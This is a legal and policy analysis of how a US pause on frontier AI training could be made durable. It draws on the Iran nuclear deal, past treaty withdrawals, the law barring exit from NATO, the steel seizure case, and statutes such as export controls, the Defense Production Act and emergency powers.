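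President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials replied that they could not legally give one. The talks failed for several reasons, but the 2018 exit had given Iran less reason to rely on an American promise. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions, and that October Iran declared the deal over.

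### Trump's own memorandum, 2026

The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. On June 17, 2026, Trump signed an interim memorandum to end the fighting and start 60 days of talks on Iran's nuclear program. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the memorandum would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them. Obama had also used waivers to ease sanctions on Iran.

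The review act has no expiry date, and senators of both parties invoked it. Lindsey Graham, who had signed the 2015 letter, insisted that Congress had to vote on any nuclear deal. Another signatory, Mike Rounds, told reporters that lawmakers would have to vote on the final deal for it to be "something other than a political agreement", according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026).

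The White House sent Congress the text on June 18. Four days later, the Treasury lifted sanctions on Iranian oil, during the 30-day period when the act forbids such relief. Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, both former State Department lawyers, argue in *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law on Reporting Iran* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the administration also failed to submit side agreements, a verification report and the president's certification. The administration appears to have relied on an unpublished Justice Department opinion.

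A possible defense is that Iran had only agreed to negotiate nuclear limits later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), such an "agreement to agree" arguably falls outside the act. The Service also noted that an administration that decides it need not submit a deal can waive sanctions without waiting for Congress, unless Congress passes a new law. Bridgeman (2026), in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, agreed that the act applied but urged Congress to repeal it, because she thought the alternatives were to prolong the war or ignore the law.

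The oil relief lasted about two weeks. In early July the administration revoked it after Iran attacked three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* (2026). Unlike in 2018, Iran had given Trump a reason to act, but he again needed no one's permission.

The nuclear talks then stalled. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reported that in November the IAEA was still asking for access to the tunnels where Iran is believed to store its most enriched uranium. On December 1 Trump told reporters that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Xiong's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

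### Would a vote in Congress have saved the deal?

Many critics of the 2015 deal think it failed because Obama never won over Congress. Majorities in both houses opposed it, and Trump had campaigned against it, so leaving lost him little support in his own party. If a dozen or more Republican senators had voted for the deal, some of them would have had their own votes to defend. But Obama would have needed 18 more senators to reach 60 and 25 more to reach 67. Iran probably would not have accepted any terms that could have won that many votes, so Obama's realistic alternative was probably no deal.

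Others conclude instead that no form of agreement available to Obama would have bound Trump. Presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties on their own authority. Even if Congress had repealed its sanctions, Trump could have reimposed most of them by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress would also have had to take away that power, which it has rarely been willing to do.

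The events of late 2017 suggest that Congress could have made more of a difference by controlling withdrawal from the deal than by approving it at the start. Republicans could then have restored the sanctions with simple majorities, but they left the decision to Trump. If the law had required Congress to vote before the United States could leave, the deal might have outlasted his first term.

An AI pause made only by executive action would be fragile on either account. A new president could cancel it on their first day in office. Companies would expect this and keep their chips, staff and plans ready, much as foreign banks prepared for sanctions to return, which would make the pause even easier to end.

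How much a statute would add depends on which account is right. If the Iran deal failed for lack of support in Congress, a training ban passed with votes from both parties should last much longer. But if no legal form can bind a president, one who opposed the ban would stop enforcing it even though Congress had passed it.

A statute would probably protect an AI pause better than it could have protected the Iran deal. The United States had promised Iran not to impose certain sanctions, but presidents kept the power to reimpose them at any time. A pause would require the government to restrain private companies. If a statute imposed those restraints, a president could not repeal it alone, and the filibuster, which helped Obama's deal survive, would make repeal harder. Companies would also hesitate to spend billions of dollars on training runs for which the next administration could prosecute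 them.

Chinese negotiators would know what happened to Iran. If an American president offered a pause by executive action, they would have good reason to offer in return only steps that China could reverse just as quickly.

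## Leaving treaties: Taiwan, arms control, climate and NATO

Some critics of the Iran deal believe that making it a treaty, with the Senate's consent, would have prevented Trump from withdrawing. That depends on who may end a ratified treaty. The Constitution sets out how the president and the Senate make treaties, but not how the country leaves them.

For most of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress shared the decision to leave a treaty. In 1846, after Congress voted on ending an agreement with Britain over Oregon, the secretary of state told his envoy in London that "Congress have spoken their will" and that the president had a duty to conform. The Congressional Research Service dates the first exit by a president alone to 1899, when William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. Ten years later, the State Department's lawyer still thought it safer to act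 jointly with Congress. Presidents began withdrawing from treaties without Congress more often under Franklin Roosevelt, and by the end of the twentieth century they usually did so. The Supreme Court has considered the practice only once.

### Goldwater v. Carter

In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognize the government in Beijing and end its 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Congress had expected this and had passed a nonbinding request that the president consult it first, but Carter did not ask for a vote.

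Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona, had argued in 1977 that the Constitution requires the Senate or Congress to have a role in ending any treaty (Teaching American History's *Speech on the Termination of the Sino-American Mutual Defense Treaty* reprints his remarks). He and other members of Congress sued. A district judge agreed with them, but an appeals court ruled for Carter. On December 13, 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the district judge to dismiss the case. The Court heard no oral argument, and its nine justices took five different positions.

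| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | This is a political question, which courts must leave to the president and Congress. |
| Powell | The case came too early, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. |
| Marshall | Agreed with the dismissal without giving reasons |
| Blackmun, White | The Court should hear full argument before deciding anything. |
| Brennan | Carter acted lawfully, because the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognize. |

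William Rehnquist reasoned that judges had no standard to apply, since the Constitution is silent on how to end treaties and different treaties may call for different procedures. Lewis Powell objected that the same logic would keep courts out of disputes the Constitution plainly resolves, such as one over a president announcing that a treaty would take effect even though the Senate had rejected it. Powell voted to dismiss only because the Senate had debated a resolution requiring its approval to end defense treaties but never held a final vote on it.

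Rehnquist was thus one vote short of a majority for keeping courts out of such disputes altogether. Only William Brennan said who was right, and he relied on the president's power to recognize foreign governments. That reasoning would not help a president leave an AI treaty, which would not involve recognizing a government. The case left open what happens when Congress has passed a law against leaving a treaty.

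Congress preserved part of the commitment in the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for the United States to keep supplying Taiwan with weapons for its defense. Because the Act is a statute, a president cannot cancel it by notifying a foreign government.

### Three arms control exits

Since then, presidents have left three major arms control treaties, all of which the Senate had approved. Each allowed a party to leave on six months' notice.

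| Treaty | Notice | Exit | President's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (1972) | December 2001 | June 2002 | George W. Bush wanted missile defenses that the treaty banned. |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (1987) | February 2019 | August 2019 | Trump cited a Russian missile that broke the treaty. |
| Open Skies (1992) | May 2020 | November 2020 | Trump cited Russian limits on observation flights. |

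The missile defense treaty is the closest parallel to an AI pause, because Bush left it after deciding that it stopped the United States from building something it needed, not because Russia had cheated. A president could say the same of a cap on training. Thirty-one House members sued, and a district court dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, at the end of 2002, six months after the United States had left the treaty.

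Congress defended the Open Skies Treaty more strongly. The treaty let 34 countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The House Armed Services Committee first proposed a ban on spending money to leave, but the law Congress enacted in December 2019 only imposed a delay. At least 120 days before the United States notified the other member countries that it was leaving, the secretaries of state and defense had to tell Congress that leaving served national security and that they had consulted those countries. Trump signed the law but declared that he would follow this part only where it was consistent with his exclusive powers.

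The secretaries informed Congress on May 22, 2020, and the administration gave formal notice of withdrawal the same day. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) records that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo described the exit as a response to Russian violations. The Democratic chairmen of two House committees called it a "direct violation" of the 2019 law, according to the American Society of International Law. Congress took no formal action.

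Skipping the delay probably decided the outcome. If the administration had waited 120 days, it could not have given notice before September 19, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. International law lets a country revoke its notice before the exit takes effect, so President Biden could have kept the United States in the treaty by sending a letter in his first two months in office. Instead, the exit took effect on November 22, after he had won the election. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) reported that neither his incoming administration nor a majority in Congress supported leaving, and warned that rejoining could be slow and complex. Biden's administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left that December.

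### Can Congress forbid an exit?

Trump ignored the delay on the advice of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, though courts and Congress do not have to follow them. The OLC explained its advice in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). This opinion appears to be the first in which the executive branch publicly claimed that the power to leave treaties belongs exclusively to the president, so Congress cannot restrict it at all.

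OLC began with the president's duties to carry out treaties and speak to foreign governments. A country leaves a treaty by exercising a withdrawal right in the text and sending a diplomatic notice, and OLC concluded that both steps belong to the president. It relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that only the president may recognize foreign governments. The Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" on their passports, partly because the nation must speak with "one voice" on recognition. OLC thought the same was true of leaving a treaty. It also knew of no treaty that had survived because Congress insisted on keeping it when a president wanted to leave.

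If OLC is right, rewording the restriction would not make it constitutional. In 1979 some senators wanted to approve SALT II, Carter's nuclear arms treaty, on condition that no president could leave it without the Senate's approval. The office advised that this condition would be unconstitutional in a reservation, a Senate resolution or a statute. It added that only the president could judge whether "extraordinary events" had endangered the country's "supreme interests", which was the treaty's test for leaving. The draft AI halt agreement has almost the same test.

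Most scholars accept a more modest version of presidential power. The 2018 Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, supports a president's right to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally under certain conditions. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, by the former climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith, the conditions are that international law permits the exit and that neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute has limited it. OLC cites the Restatement to support the president's power to withdraw, but the Restatement's conditions allow the limits that OLC rejects. OLC noted in its own 2018 opinion on the North American Free Trade Agreement that Congress had "imposed no limits" on withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the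 President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*.

Harold Koh, the former State Department lawyer, would give presidents less power than the Restatement does. In a 2018 essay, he denied that they have any general power to withdraw from agreements on their own, and proposed that leaving an agreement require the same kind of approval as joining it. Under this "mirror image" rule, a president who made an AI pause alone could end it alone, but leaving a pause treaty would require the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. Nevitt and Patel find the theory compelling but note that no court has squarely adopted it.

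Supporters of a president's power to end treaties compare them to cabinet secretaries, whom the Senate must approve but the president can dismiss alone. Opponents compare treaties to statutes, which the Constitution also calls the supreme law of the land and which no president can repeal. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) adds that Congress also interprets the Constitution when it responds to a treaty withdrawal, and argues that presidents should not have exclusive power over withdrawal in every case.

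OLC's weakest evidence is historical. It found no treaty that Congress had kept in force against a president's wishes, but it found no earlier law in which Congress had tried to prohibit or delay withdrawal either. A century in which Congress rarely objected is good evidence that presidents may withdraw when Congress is silent, but poor evidence that they may do so when a law forbids it.

### The climate convention

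On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organizations, 31 of them United Nations bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved by voice vote without opposition in 1992.

At first it was unclear whether the United States would formally leave the convention, because Trump's memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending American participation or funding, which would not by itself end a treaty obligation. The formal notice came seven weeks later. *United States of America* (2026), the United Nations' notification to the convention's members, dates the notice to February 27, 2026, and the exit to February 27, 2027. The United States is therefore still a party in December 2026, and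 Trump could still change his mind. If he does not, the United States will be the first country to leave.

Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* reported that legal experts expected environmental groups to sue. No court appears to have ruled on the exit by December 2026, and a plaintiff would face serious obstacles. Koh told Schonhardt (2026, *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*) that members of Congress could argue that Trump had nullified a legislative vote. A private plaintiff would need a personal injury, which is hard to show when "everybody is harmed by climate change". A state such as California could point to flood damage, but it would struggle to connect that damage to the exit because the convention does not require the United States to cut its emissions by any particular amount. Curtis Bradley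 of the University of Chicago guessed that if anyone could sue, the courts would either call the dispute a political question or side with Trump.

### Can a later president rejoin?

Under international law, a country becomes a party to the convention 90 days after it files the required document. The constitutional question is whether a new president would first need another 67 votes in the Senate. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers Trump's exit unlawful, thinks those votes would be nearly impossible to get.

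Biniaz and Galbraith argue that a president could rejoin the UN climate convention without a new Senate vote. The Senate consented to American membership in 1992, and its resolution did not limit that consent to a single, unbroken period. Trump ended the membership but did not repeal the resolution, so a later president could rely on it again. A president could also seek a new Senate vote, ask both houses for a statute or try to join on presidential authority alone, but relying on the 1992 resolution is the easiest lawful route.

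No court has tested the argument. The Senate could defeat it by repealing the resolution, and Congress could do so by statute. If someone sued to stop a return, the courts' reluctance to hear treaty cases would help the president who wanted to rejoin. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told Inside Climate News that if leaving is a political question, rejoining might be one too.

When approving an AI treaty, the Senate could settle in advance that a later president may rejoin without a new vote, by stating in its resolution that its consent survives a withdrawal. Rejoining would still be worth much less than it is for the climate convention, which has nearly 200 members and will continue without the United States. A treaty between two countries ends when either leaves, so if the United States left an AI pause with China, the next president would probably have to negotiate a new one. By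 then, companies in both countries might have trained models that the old limits would have prohibited.

### In and out of Paris

The 2015 Paris Agreement shows how much the Senate's consent matters. Obama joined it in 2016 as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote, and presidents have reversed the decision three times since.

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement bars a country from giving notice during its first three years as a party and then requires another year's wait, so the exit took effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden began rejoining on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on February 19, 2021 (21st Century Chronicle), 107 days after leaving. The three-year bar had expired by the time Trump returned to office. The United Nations' *United States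 of America* (2025) dates his second notice to January 27, 2025, and the exit to January 27, 2026.

Trump left both the Paris Agreement and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change by letter, and each exit in his second term took a year from notice. The Senate's 1992 vote for the convention gave it no extra protection. If anything, the vote complicated a return, because a president can rejoin Paris on the same authority Obama used, but to rejoin the convention without a new vote would have to argue that the 1992 resolution still applies. Only members of the convention can belong to Paris, so the next president would have to rejoin the convention first. The waiting periods for rejoining the two agreements total 120 days.

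In Trump's first term, the Paris Agreement's waiting rules delayed the US exit by more than three years, but they did not make him implement the agreement. He announced in 2017 that the United States would stop implementing it immediately. Until the exit took effect, the country remained a party to an agreement that its government was ignoring.

### The law against leaving NATO

Congress responded to OLC's claim in December 2023 by passing section 1250A of the annual defense act, which Biden signed. The section bars the president from suspending, ending or leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law. It also bars spending on an unapproved exit and requires the president to notify two congressional committees at least 180 days in advance. Congress had banned such spending once before, in 2019, but the new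 law appears to be the first to forbid a president to leave a treaty. One of its main sponsors was Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, whom Trump later made secretary of state.

Trump has criticized NATO for years without leaving it. In April 2026 he said he was "absolutely" considering an exit because its members had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). By October senior officials were saying they had "no plans" to leave, according to Raufoglu's *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (2026). The law may have contributed to that, but so may the military and political harm that leaving would cause.

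Some members of Congress doubt that section 1250A is enough. On September 24, 2026, Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House. The bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering an exit, end any steps toward leaving after 30 days unless Congress approved them, and speed up court review.

### Would the same clause protect an AI pause?

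Suppose Congress passes a law to carry out an AI pause and copies section 1250A into it. Three years later, a new president sends China a notice of withdrawal without asking Congress.

Someone would first have to show standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. Companies that oppose the pause could do that easily. The people it protects would find it harder, because nearly everyone would be safer if nobody trained the forbidden models, and courts generally reject complaints that the whole public shares. A company that had built monitoring equipment for the pause, or held a contract to run inspections, might have a better claim.

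The most promising plaintiff is the Senate or the House itself. The Supreme Court has usually turned away individual members who sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, but it has suggested that a chamber might have standing if it authorizes a lawsuit claiming that its vote was nullified. An early version of section 1250A included a procedure for authorizing such a lawsuit, but Congress dropped it from the final law. An AI statute should include one. Even then, a chamber would have to vote to sue, which is unlikely if the president's party controls both chambers.

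Congress could also give private parties a legal right to the pause's protections. The Congressional Research Service mentions visas and easier export rules for NATO countries as statutory benefits that people might lose if the United States left. But in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue in federal court over a violation of a statutory right without a concrete harm, so Congress cannot simply declare every citizen injured.

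With the right plaintiff, a court would probably hear the case. Powell's objection in 1979 would no longer apply, because Congress would have confronted the president by passing a statute. In 2012, at an earlier stage of the Jerusalem passport dispute, the Supreme Court held that deciding whether a law unconstitutionally limits the president is ordinary work for judges.

It is much less certain who would win. Under a test from a 1952 case about steel mills, a president who defies a statute acts with power at its "lowest ebb" and wins only if the Constitution gives that power to the president alone. In foreign affairs, the Court appears to have accepted such a claim only once, in the passport case, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow and that presidents are not free from Congress's ordinary checks. It has since taken a broad view of exclusive presidential powers in *Trump v. United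 States* (2024), on criminal immunity. Congress seems to have the better argument under existing precedents, because the Senate shares in making treaties but has no such role in recognizing governments, the power at issue in the passport case, though a foreign government would be unwise to rely on Congress winning.

The ruling might also come too late. Under international law, a head of state can withdraw a country from a treaty by following its exit clause, so China could treat the withdrawal notice as valid before American judges had decided whether it was lawful. The draft halt agreement's 12-month notice period would at least give a court more time than the six months in the missile defense treaty.

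A president could avoid the dispute by staying in the agreement but not carrying it out. In 2025, a year before giving notice, the United States skipped key meetings of the climate convention and failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions. Biniaz and Galbraith describe it as a "de facto non-Party" by then. In NATO's case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026). The administration disputed later reports that up to 40,000 troops might leave, saying it had no final plan. Section 1250A sets no minimum number of troops.

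Under an AI pause, a president could leave the American seat on the governing council empty, delay visas for inspectors, or declare one data center after another off limits for national security. Section 1250A forbids a president to "suspend" the North Atlantic Treaty as well as leave it. The same word in an AI law would cover an announced suspension, but slow visas would be harder to challenge. Even if a court blocked a withdrawal, it might not be able to make the president honor the treaty, and Congress would be left with political tools such as cutting funds, rejecting nominees or impeachment. China could respond before the courts or Congress acted, because international law generally lets a party suspend a treaty after the other side commits a serious breach. The ban on withdrawal could then keep the United States in an agreement that neither country was following.

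A domestic ban on large training runs would be harder for a president to remove than membership in the agreement. Leaving NATO would not repeal the many American laws that mention NATO, and leaving an AI pause would not repeal a criminal statute. But if the statute applies only "while the agreement is in force", the president can end the ban by withdrawing from the agreement. The ban would also be more secure if Congress based it on its power over interstate commerce. If it depends on the treaty power that the Supreme Court recognized in Missouri v. Holland, the migratory bird case, companies could argue that it lost its constitutional basis when the United States left.

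## Can a president order American companies to stop training?

A criminal ban on large training runs needs a vote in Congress. A president who wanted to act sooner, or had asked Congress and lost, would have to use laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Trump has said that he already has enough power over AI companies, and in June 2026 his administration made one of them withdraw its two best models. But the laws available to a president are much better suited to controlling who can use a model than who can train one.

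### The steel seizure case

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a nationwide strike was due to begin. He feared the strike would leave American troops short of weapons. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, not on a statute. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

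Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Courts now rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its strongest | Blocking the sale of AI chips to China under export law |
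| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Ordering a short halt after an accident that no statute covers |
| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Ordering a halt after Congress has refused to allow one |

Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes, but decided against it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave Truman a way to acquire property, but his administration considered its procedures too slow.

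The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that a president's constitutional war powers alone would justify taking enough control of the leading AI companies to decide when a pause should begin, and that a president could reasonably declare a national emergency now. Truman lost with a similar argument while American soldiers were fighting in Korea. Declaring an emergency would not help much, because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 only lets a president use powers that other statutes define.

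Courts are more likely to uphold a president's action when Congress has long tolerated similar ones. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, partly because Congress had accepted similar settlements for generations. Presidents have no comparable history of telling private companies what they may research. If Congress voted down one of the AI pause bills now before it, companies would compare that vote with Congress's 1947 refusal to authorize emergency seizures of industry, which the Court cited in *Youngstown* when it ruled against President Truman.

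A president would therefore look for a statute. Five kinds are available, and each has a limit that matters for training.

| Tool | Key limit | Does it reach training inside the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Covers the release of technology "to a foreign person" | Only indirectly, through foreign staff and customers |
| Defense Production Act | Orders must "promote the national defense" | Yes for reports on training; uncertain for a halt |
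| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The threat must come "in whole or in substantial part" from abroad | Only where a foreign country or national has an interest |
| Procurement and supply-chain laws | Conditions must serve "economical and efficient" government buying | Only for companies that want federal business |
| Criminal law | The main hacking statute punishes access "without authorization" | No |

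### The June order and the ban on Anthropic's models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

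An earlier draft called for 90 days rather than 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PBS reported that Trump canceled a signing in May because he disliked that month's text. Under the final order, the testing provisions also cannot be read to authorize "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI development or release. A participating company could keep training its next model throughout the 30 days.

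Ten days later the administration used a much more forceful tool. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a license. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company complied by disabling both models for everyone, because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice.

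The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Such letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment, and officials had often used them to stop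 sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

It was also the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He found the legal authority plausible, most clearly for a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. The authority is less clear for customers who only type questions and read the answers, because they never receive the weights. The government could argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building cyberattack software.

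Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more skeptical. The regulations do not treat "theoretical or potential access" to technology as a release of it. They also exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens the government's best argument about access, which is that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Mayer Brown adds that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate.

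An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and the following week it withdrew the June 12 letter. DW reported that the department withdrew the letter after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government. The ban lasted less than three weeks and ended without settling whether access to a model is an export.

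The letter did not stop Anthropic from training. Export law could slow a company by keeping foreign researchers away from its models and cutting off foreign customers, which could severely hurt a company that depends heavily on either. But a company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept Fable running for Americans, and one willing to do without foreign staff and customers could train a model of any size.

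### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act comes closer to covering domestic training, because Congress wrote it to direct American industry. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI survey written before Trump returned to office, ranked it first among the laws that might support federal oversight.

The act's strongest use in a pause is probably collecting information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act that required companies to report large training runs, the results of safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. Trump rescinded the order, but a later president could issue a similar one. The institute considered the main legal objections to Biden's order weak, though it noted that officials had mostly used this power for one-time surveys of an industry, not for continuing reports. A president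 who had promised China advance notice of large training runs could use the act to learn about them, but would still need a way around the Trade Secrets Act before giving China the details.

The act also protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for the national defense. The institute suggests that such an agreement could include a pause in training or a limit on how quickly training runs grow. The protection would remove an obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back a product normally risk an antitrust case. But the agreement would not bind a company that declined to join, and one such company could be enough to make the others quit.

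Forcing that company to stop would require the act's power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". A president could try to allocate AI chips only to companies that accepted the pause, or order the others to put different work first. The institute called this "unprecedentedly aggressive". Critics of Biden's reporting rule objected more broadly that the act is about production, not restriction.

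A wartime precedent weakens that objection. In October 1942 the War Production Board, a federal agency, ordered the country's nonessential gold mines to close. It used powers to allocate materials that Congress had granted in almost the same words it later used in the Defense Production Act. So a president has used such powers to shut down a lawful American industry. But the board closed the mines to free miners and equipment for producing copper and other metals needed for the war. An order that left AI chips idle would serve no such defense purpose unless a court accepted that avoiding a catastrophe is itself a form of national defense.

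Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the president must also find that it is a "scarce and critical material" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Nobody has tested how that requirement applies to a data center a company already owns. The act's own maximum penalty for willful violations is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is small for the industry, but the prison term would presumably matter to executives.

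In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's Claude models without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government could demand faster access to an existing product far more easily than a retrained model, because a regulation generally lets companies refuse orders for "an item not supplied". An order to stop training wouldn't require a company to supply any product, so it is even further from the act's ordinary use.

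The act also expires unless Congress renews it. As of February, the latest extension ran only through September 2026, although CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration was still turning to it in October to finance fuel production.

### Emergency powers after the tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve foreign countries or their nationals. It is the main statute behind American sanctions. In 2025 Trump became the first president to use it to impose tariffs, which covered imports from almost every country.

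The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held that the act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight". According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court distinguished the power to regulate from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The vote was 6 to 3, with Justices Kavanaugh, Alito and Thomas dissenting.

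The holding itself changes little for AI, because a halt to training is not a tax and the act expressly lets presidents prohibit things. The reasoning is more of a problem for a president. Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before letting the executive branch make decisions of vast economic importance. Shutting down the leading projects of one of the country's largest industries would plainly be a major question. The three liberal justices in the majority reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. Even with all three dissenters' votes, a president would need to persuade at least two justices from that majority that the act allows a halt. Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, and a president enforcing a deal with China would make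 the same argument.

The act's requirement of a foreign interest is the greater difficulty. The act could clearly cover a Chinese company that rented American chips to train a model, and Biden relied on it to propose a rule that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers doing this. But the act covers an American company training on its own chips only if a foreign country or national has an interest in the transaction. Government lawyers might point to foreign shareholders, but a court that had just refused to read the word "regulate" broadly would probably hesitate to let the president control a whole company because foreigners owned a minority stake.

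A president could instead block imports of the chips, since most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. That would slow the growth of American data centers but would not affect a company's existing clusters. It would also harm every other buyer of those chips.

The emergency must also come largely from abroad. A president could meet that condition by pointing to Chinese AI projects or foreign theft of American models. It would be much harder to meet if the danger were an American company losing control of its own system, which is one of the main reasons people want a pause. Nobody knows whether a model's weights fall under the act's exception for "informational materials".

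One older emergency law, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, does allow a president to shut down equipment inside the United States. It covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress was thinking of radio transmitters that could guide enemy aircraft. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the section could conceivably cover computers in data centers, but that a president is unlikely to use it.

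### Contracts and the supply-chain label

The government can also decide whom it buys from. Under the Procurement Act, a president may attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. A contract clause could require AI suppliers to stay below a compute threshold, and it could forbid other contractors from dealing with a company that exceeded it. The institute thinks even the broader clause would probably survive in court. But several federal appeals courts later refused to let Biden use the same act to require vaccinations for contractors' employees, which gives some reason for doubt.

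A company can avoid such conditions by giving up government work. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth $200 million, which is small compared with the revenue of a leading AI company. The wider clause would matter more, because the largest cloud providers are federal contractors.

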